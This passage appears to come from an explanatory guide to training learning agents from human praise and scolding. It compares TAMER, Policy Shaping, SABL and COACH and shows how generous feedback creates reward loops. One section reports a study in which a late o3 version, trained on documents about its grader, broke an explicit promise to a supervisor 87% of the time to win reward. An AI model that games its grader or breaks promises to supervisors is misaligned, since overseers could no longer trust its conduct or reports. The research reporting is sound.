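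Yet people did teach action-signalling learners the whole task in Experiment 3. Perhaps a dog's direction matters more to people when they watch one dog walk a whole route than when they watch 24 dogs take one step each. The experiments don't test that explanation, so a designer should look for both patterns in her own pilot.

The reduction in rewards can also be interpreted in more than one way. After seven perfect days in Experiment 2b, the six-step loop earned only +0.19 on average (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55), so it was no longer reliably positive. People may have been using rewards as incentives and weaning the dog off them. Or they may have had less to say once the dog knew the way, like Cobot's satisfied users. Experiment 3 favours the second explanation. If people cut rewards to stop dogs from exploiting them, they should have cut them faster for the dogs that did so, but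 they didn't. However, Experiment 3 lasted only ten days, and the exploiting dogs never had a long run of perfect performances.

The effect of people's feedback can also differ from what they mean by it. Some participants may have intended their biscuits as incentives but not done the arithmetic. This matters little for the choice of learner, which receives the same feedback either way. It matters for coaching, because people who think in incentives may only need help with the arithmetic, while people who are commenting on the learner's actions would have to change what they mean by a reward.

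All of these experiments used one map with a four-step correct route, and the learners had no rewards except the teacher's. A delivery robot might also earn a reward for each parcel it delivers, which could outweigh the praise it would gain from its owner by repeating a loop. Ho and colleagues accept that people may mix the two uses of feedback, and that even as a signal, a reward depends on being pleasant. Nobody would naturally choose an electric shock to mean "well done". There is strong evidence that ordinary feedback can trap a learner that looks ahead and collects it, but weaker evidence about what exactly people are communicating.

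### Why comments can teach more than incentives

In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues argue that learners should treat feedback as a comment on their actions, even before anyone measures how people teach. Their argument rests on the difference between reward and value. Eating honey is rewarding. Opening the jar isn't rewarding in itself, but it has value because it leads to eating the honey. A teacher often already knows the value of a step, so telling the learner directly is the quickest way to help.

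If the learner treats a teacher's feedback as reward, the teacher has to convey value indirectly and add punishments to block any loops that her rewards create. Larger tasks need more punishments, and she has to watch for every detour the learner might try.

A learner that takes feedback as information about value can also use it to judge actions it hasn't tried. A toddler scolded for climbing onto a chair can work out that the next steps, climbing onto the counter and playing with the shiny knife, are bad ideas too. And if a teacher rewards only the best action, the learner can conclude, without trying the alternatives, that they are no better.

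The two readings also lead to different behaviour after the teacher leaves. A reward-maximising learner will gradually unlearn what praise taught it once the praise stops, while a learner that reads feedback as information has no reason to. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, these children were still eating more of it than children who had received no rewards.

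Ho and colleagues draw most of their evidence for these abilities from research on imitation and preferences, and they call it circumstantial for evaluative feedback. They also point out that biologists expected animals to coach their young with rewards and punishments but have found little sign of it. Meerkats do teach their pups, but by giving them disabled scorpions to practise on. Ho and colleagues suggest that coaching is rare because feedback isn't worth giving to a learner that can't work out what the teacher means, though they allow that coaching may just be hard to detect in the wild.

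Researchers who build learning agents largely accept that human feedback isn't a reward in the formal sense. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this recognition as the central theoretical contribution of work on training agents with human feedback. It doesn't settle what feedback should mean instead, and algorithms that treat it as communication interpret it in different ways.

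### What else a punishment can mean

Experiments support the idea that punishment between people carries a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and sometimes preferred it. They also expected learning to depend on how easily the punished person could work out what the punishment was for. These are beliefs, and they may be wrong about how well people learn from punishment.

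People also punish when nobody will receive the message. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, participants paid to punish unfair behaviour even when the culprit would never find out. They punished more often and more heavily when the culprit would find out, so communication was only part of the motive. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* describes a similar result from a game in which players could cooperate with or betray a partner. Players who could tell the partner about their feelings punished betrayal less, but they were far from giving up punishment.

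A teacher who scolds a robot may be venting, and the likelihood in the Bayesian update can allow for this. With the "2" in Ho and colleagues' formula, one scolding divides the odds that a step is correct by 2.7. Changing the 2 to a 1 lowers that divisor to 1.6, so the learner needs more scoldings to become equally sure that the step is wrong.

What someone learns from a punishment also depends on what they think of the punisher. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) asked people to judge punishments in hypothetical societies. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants rated how wrong the act was and how just, selfish and biased the authority was, before and after seeing the punishment. Their initial beliefs affected how much their ratings changed. In the paper's model, the same punishment can rationally lead one observer to conclude that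 an act was wrong and another to see the authority as less legitimate.

The basic action-signalling learner can't draw the second conclusion because it models uncertainty only about the target policy, not about the teacher. That is reasonable for a robot with one well-meaning owner. An agent that takes feedback from the public, as Cobot did, may also need to estimate how much to trust each person.

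### Models that work out what their grader wants

Large language models can also learn to pursue reward at the expense of what their developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents about what their automated grader rewards. After training on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task over honesty, the late version broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87% of the time, compared with 9% after documents describing the reverse. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

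Like the reward-maximising dog, the late model follows the source of reward when that conflicts with the intended behaviour. But its case involves no loop and no human teacher whose praise an algorithm has misread. The dog also doesn't need to know that a teacher exists, whereas Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what it rewards. In that respect the model is closer to an action-signalling learner, which also infers a judge's standards. So inference is a safeguard only if the learner uses what it infers to do what the teacher wants, even where something else would score better.

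### Look for loops in the pilot data

A designer can check for positive reward cycles before building anything. For each participant in Experiment 1a, Ho and colleagues took the feedback for every step, calculated the behaviour that would earn the most reward, and checked whether it returned to the same tile. With γ at 0.99, it returned for 38 of the 39 participants. The same calculation works on a pilot log if the task is small. The log won't include steps the learner never took, so the designer has to show people those steps separately and ask for feedback. For a larger task, she can train a simulated learner on a model of the feedback and watch for states it keeps revisiting.

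How the two learners respond depends on the pattern of feedback. The results below are for the yard, with γ at 0.9 and an action-signalling learner that starts with no preference between policies.

| The teacher's pattern | Reward-maximising learner | Action-signalling learner |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards correct steps and leaving the garden, punishes errors | Circles through the garden | Learns the task |
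| Rewards any step onto the path | Paces up and down the path | Can't tell forwards from backwards |
| Rewards entering the house, punishes only entering the garden | Learns the task | Has too little evidence about which way to go |
| Rewards entering the house, punishes backward steps and entering the garden | Learns the task | Learns the task |

Ho and colleagues' participants rarely used the patterns in the last two rows. If people in a pilot mostly use the first pattern, the designer should treat feedback as evidence about the target policy. If they mostly use the second, the learner also needs to know which places are part of the path, so that it can treat praise as being about the place and learn the direction from another source.

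Some signals are quantities to maximise, such as parcels delivered or battery power saved. An agent can treat those as reward and still treat its owner's praise as evidence, if the designer records the two separately. If the designer combines them in a single score, the agent can't tell which part was praise.

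## Choose a learning rule that fits human feedback

A designer who treats feedback as a comment on the learner's actions still has to decide what the feedback means. Praise might be a score that the teacher would give the same action every time, a vote that the action is right, or a sign only that the action was better than what the learner usually does. The algorithms in this section are based on different interpretations, and the differences matter most when the teacher's praise gets weaker, when she says nothing and when her standards rise.

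### TAMER predicts the teacher's score

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats feedback as a score for what the learner has just done. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive teacher has already considered where an action leads, so the learner doesn't need to add up later rewards. It only has to predict her score for each action, Ĥ(s,a), and take the action with the highest prediction. After feedback h, a TAMER learner that keeps a table revises one entry:

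Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + α(h − Ĥ(s,a))

This is the Q-learning update with γ set to 0, except that TAMER makes no update when the teacher is silent, because she may have stopped paying attention or may have left satisfied. For tasks too large for a table, the learner predicts scores from features of the situation, so praise in one situation also raises its predictions in similar ones.

Fido would get home with this rule. On the tile next to the house, his prediction would approach +1 for going in and −1 for stepping into the garden, no matter how much praise he could earn by circling.

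Knox and Stone had nine people train TAMER agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, people's agents were clearing about 66 lines per game by their third game. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm they tried reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. The best Tetris programs of the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games to reach that level. TAMER's advantage is speed, which matters most for a robot that can't fail thousands of times while it learns.

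These agents never acted at random. They tried something new when scolding lowered the predicted score for one action below that of another. If the teacher responds to mistakes with silence instead, TAMER does not update its predictions, so the wrong action keeps its score.

### Spread late feedback over recent actions

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that people's feedback typically arrives about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to. By then a fast robot has moved on to other actions. TAMER therefore divides each piece of feedback among recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the teacher meant each one.

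Suppose a robot acts every 0.3 seconds, and every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. The latest action overlaps with 0.1 seconds of that 0.6-second window, so it gets a sixth of the credit. The action before it gets half, and the one before that gets a third. The learner predicts a score for this weighted mix, compares it with the teacher's score and adjusts each estimate in proportion to its share. If α is 0.6 and all three estimates start at 0, a score of +1 raises them by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

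The window has to suit the people and the interface. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a window of 0.2 to 4 seconds for a video game. The reactions to real-world robot errors described earlier took much longer on average. A designer can measure the delay in a pilot by having a scripted robot make obvious mistakes at known times.

Feedback can also come before the action it is meant for. Sophie's teachers rewarded objects they wanted her to use next. TAMER doesn't credit feedback to actions that begin after it, so it assigns this guidance to the wrong action.

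### How weaker praise undoes a lesson

MacGlashan and colleagues found that praising a correct behaviour could make TAMER unlearn it. They trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to stay still when it saw a pink ball, giving it many rapid rewards that added up to a high score. Next they trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

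Suppose the robot had predicted a score of 4 for staying still and 2 for moving. With α at 0.8, a single reward of +1 lowers the prediction for staying to 4 + 0.8 × (1 − 4) = 1.6, which is below the prediction for moving. The teacher meant that the robot was still doing the right thing, but TAMER lowered the prediction because her mild praise scored less than 4.

A satisfied teacher can therefore undo her own work by praising less warmly. If she stops praising an action altogether, the original TAMER makes no update, but when she praises other actions in similar situations, their predicted scores can rise past that action's score. Recording silence as a score of 0 makes the problem worse. With α at 0.3, ten silent repetitions would cut a predicted score of 1 to 0.03.

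*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), by TAMER's inventors Knox and Stone, recommends giving recent feedback more weight because they expect a teacher's standards to change. This helps the learner follow a teacher who changes her mind, but it also lets one recent, mild "good" override several earlier, enthusiastic ones.

### Policy Shaping counts votes

Policy Shaping ignores the strength of feedback and counts each piece as a vote on whether an action is good. It describes the teacher with one number, C, which is the probability that a vote is correct. If Δ is the number of positive votes for an action minus the number of negative ones, the probability that the action is good is

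C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

*Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues) sets C, the assumed probability that a piece of feedback is correct, to 0.7. The agent then estimates a 70% chance that an action is good after one positive vote, and 84% after two. A mild "good" counts as much as an enthusiastic one, so it can't lower the agent's estimate of an action the teacher praised earlier.

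The learner can combine these votes with a reward of its own, such as points in a game. It runs Q-learning, converts the Q-values into a probability of taking each action, multiplies each one by the probability that the action is good, and rescales the results. Suppose Q-learning gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, and the teacher has praised right once. She has said nothing about left, so its probability of being good is 0.5 and it scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Right scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If she praises right again, its score rises to 0.34, which is higher than left's.

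The action-signalling dog worked much the same way, but it assumed that each tile had exactly one correct step. Policy Shaping evaluates each action separately, so several can be good at once. This mattered when Cederborg and colleagues tested the algorithm on Pac-Man. In their test, 26 people judged the moves in recorded games, and a simulated teacher judged the same moves by comparing them with a strategy that always wins.

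Learners scored higher with human teachers than with the simulated one on both boards, although the researchers had expected the opposite. On one board, they averaged 354 points without a teacher, 372 with the simulated teacher and 413 with people. The simulated teacher had marked down winning moves that weren't part of its own strategy, whereas a person may approve of several ways to win.

Policy Shaping also treats every vote as independent. As Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge, someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again, so five scoldings for a good move are much weaker evidence than the formula implies. Votes also never expire, so if a teacher praises a clumsy action ten times while the learner is struggling and later decides it isn't good enough, she has to scold the learner for it ten times just to bring the count back to zero.

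### SABL gives silence a meaning

The Pac-Man teachers were silent 30% of the time on average. Some people reliably say nothing after a mistake, and others say nothing after a correct action. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) is an action-signalling learner that takes these habits into account.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, describe a teacher with three numbers. The first, ε, is the probability that she misjudges an action. The others are her probability of staying silent when she thinks an action was right, μ+, and when she thinks it was wrong, μ−. The probability of silence is then

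(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− after a correct action, and

εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− after a wrong one.

A teacher who praises often and rarely scolds might have μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. She would then be silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so each silence divides the odds that an action was correct by about 6. Each praise multiplies them by 19. For a teacher with the opposite habit, silence multiplies the odds by about 6. If a teacher responds to right and wrong actions equally often, silence carries no information. SABL picks the policy that makes all the feedback and silences most likely.

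The designer has to give SABL the values of μ+ and μ−, but a second version, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is correct in some situations, I-SABL estimates how often the teacher was silent after right and wrong actions in those situations. It then uses those estimates to interpret her silence elsewhere.

Loftin and colleagues tested both versions in an online game in which people trained a dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a learner that ignored silence, as TAMER does, and 19% for one that counted silence as zero reward, as Cobot did. In a second study, with recruits from dog-training forums, I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%.

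In a larger task with simulated teachers, wrong assumptions about silence slowed learning or made it fail. When the teacher was usually silent after mistakes, a SABL learner that expected this found the target policy in 65 steps on average, and I-SABL took 69. A learner that expected feedback after both right and wrong actions took 153. One that assumed silence meant approval failed in most runs, because it treated the silence after its mistakes as encouragement. A designer who doesn't know what silence means should have the learner ignore it or infer its meaning.

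People's feedback habits vary with who they are. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues classified 227 sessions from the two online studies. In 125 of them, the teacher usually responded to correct actions but not to mistakes, and in 93 the teacher usually responded to both. In only six did the teacher usually scold mistakes and say nothing about correct actions. But the researchers had deliberately recruited dog trainers, many of whom use only rewards. In a third study, with paid Mechanical Turk workers, people usually responded to both correct actions and mistakes in about 86% of the sessions analysed. Whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made no clear difference.

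In about 85% of sessions in the first study, people ended with the same habit they began with, so what I-SABL learns early will usually stay true for the session. People gave the wrong explicit feedback about 8.5% of the time in the first two studies and 3.4% in part of the third. For a task this easy to judge, a C of 0.7 would make the learner give feedback too little weight.

Cederborg and colleagues' results on silence seem to point the other way. Their learners did better when they treated silence as approval, even when the researchers had told teachers that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better. But the recorded player was fairly competent, and learners trained on made-up votes approving every recorded move also did better than learners trained on votes condemning every move. When most actions are good, assuming that silence means approval will usually be right, whatever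 the teacher intended. A learner that starts from scratch makes far more mistakes, so the same assumption would be riskier.

SABL can still misread silence, because it assumes that the teacher's response depends only on the latest situation and action. In the shape-sorting study, people supervising a robot arm let more mistakes pass when the robot was incompetent, so μ− would have changed as the robot improved. SABL would also treat a teacher's silence during a phone call as a judgement of the agent's action.

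### The same step, praised or scolded

TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL all assume that a teacher's response to an action doesn't depend on how the learner has been behaving. TAMER can adapt if the teacher's scores change, but it can't represent why they changed. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles.

Some participants had a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green, some had an "alright" dog that took the long way round, and some had a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told people which kind of dog they had, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the long way round. The table shows people's feedback for the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

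| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step therefore drew praise from people whose dog had been bad and scolding from the others. The difference between the alright and good dogs wasn't statistically significant. Telling people how good their dog was may also have encouraged them to judge it against its past, so the effect could be smaller when a teacher has to work out the learner's ability. Even so, a reversal from praise to scolding is a serious problem for any rule that adds up or averages feedback over a whole session.

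### COACH reinforces improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this finding. It treats feedback as an estimate of an action's *advantage*:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a now and then behaving as usual. V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start, which is the average of the Q-values weighted by how often the learner takes each action. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. The feedback each one should get depends on the learner's habits:

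| Learner's usual choice | V(s) | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always the worst | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Each equally often | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Almost always the best | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action earns +1 when it is better than what the learner currently does and −1 when it is worse. Praise for the best action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, so a satisfied teacher can stop giving praise without misleading the learner.

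COACH keeps a set of preferences, θ, that determine π(a|s), the probability of taking each action. After feedback f, it changes them by

θ ← θ + αf ∇log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the preferences in that direction, negative feedback moves them the other way, and no feedback leaves them unchanged. For example, suppose two actions are equally likely, α is 1, and the common softmax formula turns preferences into probabilities. A reward of +1 for the first action raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, and a weaker reward of +0.2 then raises it to 0.75. Under TAMER, the weaker reward would have lowered the action's predicted score.

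To handle late feedback, COACH applies it to the decision made a fixed time earlier, about 0.2 seconds on the TurtleBot. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of earlier decisions, so that feedback can affect a whole sequence of them. At each step, the existing record is multiplied by a factor λ. For ordinary rewards and punishments, λ was 0.95 and the TurtleBot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a decision made a second earlier got about a fifth as much credit. For a special +4 reward, λ was 0.9999, so the reward reinforced almost everything the robot had recently done.

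This made it possible to borrow a method from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave the +4 reward. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers, though, and used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit.

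### What COACH gives up

COACH doesn't estimate what score an action deserves. Suppose a teacher always gives an adequate action +1 and a better one +2, whatever the learner has been doing. Once TAMER has tried both, it will choose the better one, while COACH strengthens both. If the learner already takes the adequate action nearly every time, repeated praise can make that action so dominant that the learner never tries the better one. And when the teacher leaves, COACH has no model of her scores to keep learning from.

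It also depends on praise fading, at least when the trace is long. Suppose Fido gets the same feedback that earlier sent him round the garden, and he steps down from the tile next to the house and walks round to it again. With λ at 0.9, the downward step collects −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.44, compared with 1 for going indoors, so the positive reward cycle returns. With λ at 0.5, the same step collects −0.125, so the scolding still outweighs the praise that follows.

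Teachers may not withdraw praise fast enough to prevent this, since participants in Ho and colleagues' study reduced it only slowly. The alright dog in MacGlashan and colleagues' own experiment also fits the formula poorly. Its behaviour never changed, so its advantage should have been about 0, yet people scolded it. They seem to have compared the dog with the target behaviour as well as with its past.

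Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, studied teachers who don't give advantage feedback. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy if the teacher rewards only the immediate result of each step, or marks each action 1 for right and 0 for wrong, because COACH doesn't account for the discount factor. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They proved that it converges under both of these kinds of feedback and under advantage feedback, though not always to the best possible policy.

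For right-or-wrong marks, that proof assumes that a learner following the target policy keeps earning 1 at every step forever. But Fido's day ends when he goes indoors. If leaving the garden counts as right and γ is 0.9, going home from the middle-left tile is worth 2.7, while circling forever is worth about 7.6. To keep the learner from circling, the designer would have to keep giving credit after it reaches the goal, or use a rule that judges each action separately.

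### Versions with neural networks

The original TAMER and COACH used simple models with features chosen by hand. Learning from raw images takes far more data, more than a human teacher can supply. To need less feedback, Deep TAMER and Deep COACH each train part of a neural network before teaching starts, so that it compresses images from the task into 100 numbers. The teacher's feedback then has to train only the smaller remaining part. Both methods also store the feedback and reuse it.

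With 15 minutes of feedback, Warnell and colleagues' Deep TAMER learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than people do. Other deep reinforcement learning methods of the time trained for days and scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on two Minecraft tasks: walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room clockwise. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed at all. On patrol it often stopped, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. It could also get stuck turning left and right, because its credit windows overlapped and feedback on one turn was also applied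 to the other.

Plain COACH did badly, sometimes favoring one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change its choice. Deep COACH prevents this by keeping the probabilities of different actions close together, so a few feedback signals can change which action is most probable. It always takes the most probable action, because random choices would confuse the teacher.

Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that ordinary people would do as well. Two of them did all the training, over five trials of one task and three of the other. Most of their feedback in the block task was negative, whereas most of the public's feedback to Sophie was positive.

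### Which assumption has held up

All these rules assume that feedback is a comment on recent behaviour, and there is good evidence for this. The idea that comments also depend on the learner's past performance has gained support too. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analysed continuous scores from 50 people who had watched agents learn three video games, and found that nearly identical behaviour often got very different scores at different times. This could be because people's standards changed or because they weren't paying attention, and the paper's plots don't show which.

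Another test supports the idea that teachers' standards change during a session. Ji and Chen converted the scores into comparisons, but only between moments less than five seconds apart, so the teacher's standards would have had little time to change. They treated differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons to guide the agent after the teacher had left. When they removed the five-second limit and compared scores from across the whole session, the agents did worse. If the inconsistency were only random noise, the limit shouldn't have helped.

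In all three games, comparing nearby scores worked better than training a model to predict the raw scores when the feedback came from the 15 people with the best results on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the raw-score model in one game. Combining votes from all 50 people's reward models gave the best results overall. Comparing nearby scores therefore corrects for drift in a teacher's standards, but not for careless scoring.

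Recent reviews accept that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes this as the more accurate picture of human feedback, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treats it as established. Both cite the 2017 work, so they add little independent evidence. The precise claim that feedback equals advantage is much weaker, because people scolded the alright dog and praise declined slowly in Ho and colleagues' study. A designer can rely on the direction of the effect but shouldn't expect the numbers to match the formula.

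### Match the rule to the teacher's habits

The designer can use the pilot log to find out which assumption fits best. She should pick a few actions that recur throughout training and compare the feedback they got early and late. She should also compare how often people were silent after correct actions and after wrong ones.

| Teaching habit in the log | Rule to try first | What could go wrong |
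|---|---|---|
| Scores an action much the same early and late, and scolds mistakes | TAMER | Milder praise later lowers the score of a good action |
| Marks actions as right or wrong, and accepts several good ones | Policy Shaping | Old votes outweigh a change of mind |
| Usually says nothing after mistakes, or nothing after correct actions | I-SABL | Silence caused by distraction counts as evidence |
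| Praises a middling action at first, then scolds it once the learner can do better | COACH | The learner commits to one action too early, or praise doesn't fade |
| Changes standards during the session, and leaves before training ends | A reward model trained on comparisons between nearby scores | One careless teacher can spoil the model |
| Rewards only the immediate result of each step | Q-learning or E-COACH | A positive reward cycle pays better than finishing |

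## Set how far ahead and how fast the learner learns

After picking a learning rule, the designer has to set its parameters, chiefly the discount factor γ (how far ahead the learner looks) and the learning rate α (how far one piece of feedback moves its estimates). Engineers usually tune both so that a program learns well on its own. When a person teaches the program, these settings also affect whether the teacher can predict what their feedback will do.

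### One scolding, two results

Suppose a dog steps onto a tile where its best next action has an estimated value of 0.8. Its estimate for the step was 0, α is 0.9, and the teacher scolds it at −0.5. With γ at 0, the new estimate is

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45

With γ at 0.9, it is

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.198

The same scolding makes the step less attractive to the first dog and more attractive to the second. To discourage the second dog, the teacher would need a punishment stronger than −0.72, enough to more than cancel γ times the value of the next tile. She usually can't see that value, and it changes as she teaches. If it passes about 1.1, even a punishment of −1 raises the dog's estimate for the step. Values can easily get that high, because a dog that can collect +1 at every step will eventually value its position at 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

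The discount factor, γ, applies to each step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. One project used a γ of 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds to train the controller of a prosthetic limb, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% as much as an immediate one. With steps of 0.8 seconds, the same γ would give that reward about 99% of its value. A designer should therefore work out how much γ discounts rewards per second before copying it from another project.

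### Positive circuits

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) was the first paper to point out that researchers had mostly chosen a lower discount factor, γ, when the rewards came from people. When a programmer writes the reward function, γ is rarely below 0.9. With human rewards, for example, Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie used 0.75, while TAMER in effect uses 0.

Knox and Stone thought these lower values worked because people are generous with reward. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines a game. With that much reward, the learner can probably find some loop of actions that earns more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone called such loops *positive circuits*, and these are the positive reward cycles that kept Fido out of the house. If γ is 1, repeating such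 a loop forever has infinite value, so no reward for finishing can match it. At 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step still has a value of about 50.

The researchers first tested the idea on "mountain car", a task in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. They built 19 models of human reward from the records of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents. They had a reinforcement learner practise on each model at 15 discount factors (γ), for 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps. All 19 learners finished with the worst possible score at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet all 19 collected more predicted reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many of the learners at γ = 1 had driven well at first, so a short test would have missed the problem.

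Those 19 people had been teaching a short-sighted learner, and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. So in a second experiment, each person taught a learner that already used the discount factor being tested, which was one of five. People used a reward key and a punishment key to guide a robot frog to water through a maze of 30 tiles, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Training stopped after the frog reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

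In Knox and Stone's experiment, the frog reached the water all five times for 10 of 10 people at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. These counts are inferred from the group sizes and significance tests, because the paper plots the success rates without printing them. The groups were small, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is too large to attribute to chance.

In every group, the trainers whose frogs never reached the water gave a higher ratio of reward to punishment than those whose frogs got there at least once. People did adapt, and most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 punished more than they rewarded. One person in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. But half of the people who mostly punished still created a positive circuit, as did 35 of the 42 people overall.

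Giving only punishment would remove the circuits, because reaching the water would be the quickest way to end the punishment. But it would also teach a robot to drive off a cliff if that ended the attempt sooner. Knox and Stone rejected this solution because a designer doesn't know in advance which endings the teacher will want.

### Let the learner carry on after the goal

An *episodic* task ends when the learner reaches the goal, and so does the reward. In a *continuing* task, the learner can keep earning reward after that. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) turned the maze into a continuing task by making the frog treat reaching the water as a step back to the start. When the frog updates its estimate for the final step, it adds the discounted value of the starting tile, whereas an episodic learner would add nothing.

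Fido's yard shows why this helps. With γ at 0.9, circling was worth 5.29 and going home only 2.71. If going home returns Fido to the start, he can earn +1 at every step for ever, which is worth 10. A teacher's general generosity also no longer affects how the plans rank, because adding 0.5 to every reward adds 5 to the value of every plan. In the episodic version, the same bonus adds most to whichever plan lasts longest.

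Making the task continuing works only if the correct route earns more reward per step than any loop. If a teacher rewards every step onto the path, as some of Ho and colleagues' participants did, pacing up and down earns as much per step as going home, so the dog still wouldn't learn to go in.

To test the idea, Knox and Stone used an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which predicts the teacher's score for each action, as TAMER does, and then plans ahead with a map of the maze. Every 20 milliseconds it recalculates the value of all 30 tiles:

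V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s,a) + γV(s′)]

Here Ĥ(s,a) is the predicted score for an action, V(s′) is the value of the tile it leads to, and the maximum is over the available actions. The frog took a step every 0.8 seconds, so the algorithm had time for about 40 sweeps of the maze between steps, enough to keep its plans up to date with the latest feedback.

This time, 107 people trained the frog. It reached the water all five times for 19 of 23 people with the discount factor γ at 0.99, 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. Results did not differ significantly between any of the discount factors below 1. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward.

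They then tested whether looking further ahead helped. They blocked the usual route two tiles before the water and gave each successfully trained frog 100 steps to find another way. Of the frogs with γ at 0.99, 9 of 19 found one, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. They also started the frogs from ten different tiles off the best route, and 18 of the 19 frogs with γ at 0.99 reached the water from all ten. These frogs may have seen more of those tiles during training, which would have made this test easier for them. The blocked-route test is better evidence that they had learned where to go as well as which steps to take.

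### Large tasks bring the problem back

VI-TAMER can recalculate every tile because there are only 30. A household robot can't do this for every situation it might meet, so it has to focus on those it could soon reach. Knox and Stone tested a version of the algorithm that planned this way, with γ at 0.99 in the continuing maze. With this version, the median frog took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

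The proposed explanation is that generous feedback makes familiar places look good. Tiles the learner has never considered keep their starting value of 0, while praise raises the values of the tiles around it, so it stays where it is and never gets close enough to the water for anyone to reward it there. Starting every tile with a high value would encourage exploration, but the learner would spend a long time ignoring its teacher, who might give up.

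Another experiment added a pit that sent the frog back to the start. VI-TAMER again did much better when the task was continuing. In the episodic version, the more limited planner did better, probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits. An engineer who compared the two only on the episodic task would therefore have picked the weaker planner.

In 2014, Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for applications of the time, and recommended far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a direction for research. The reason for their caution still applies wherever a learner can't plan over the whole task.

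### The same arithmetic in language models

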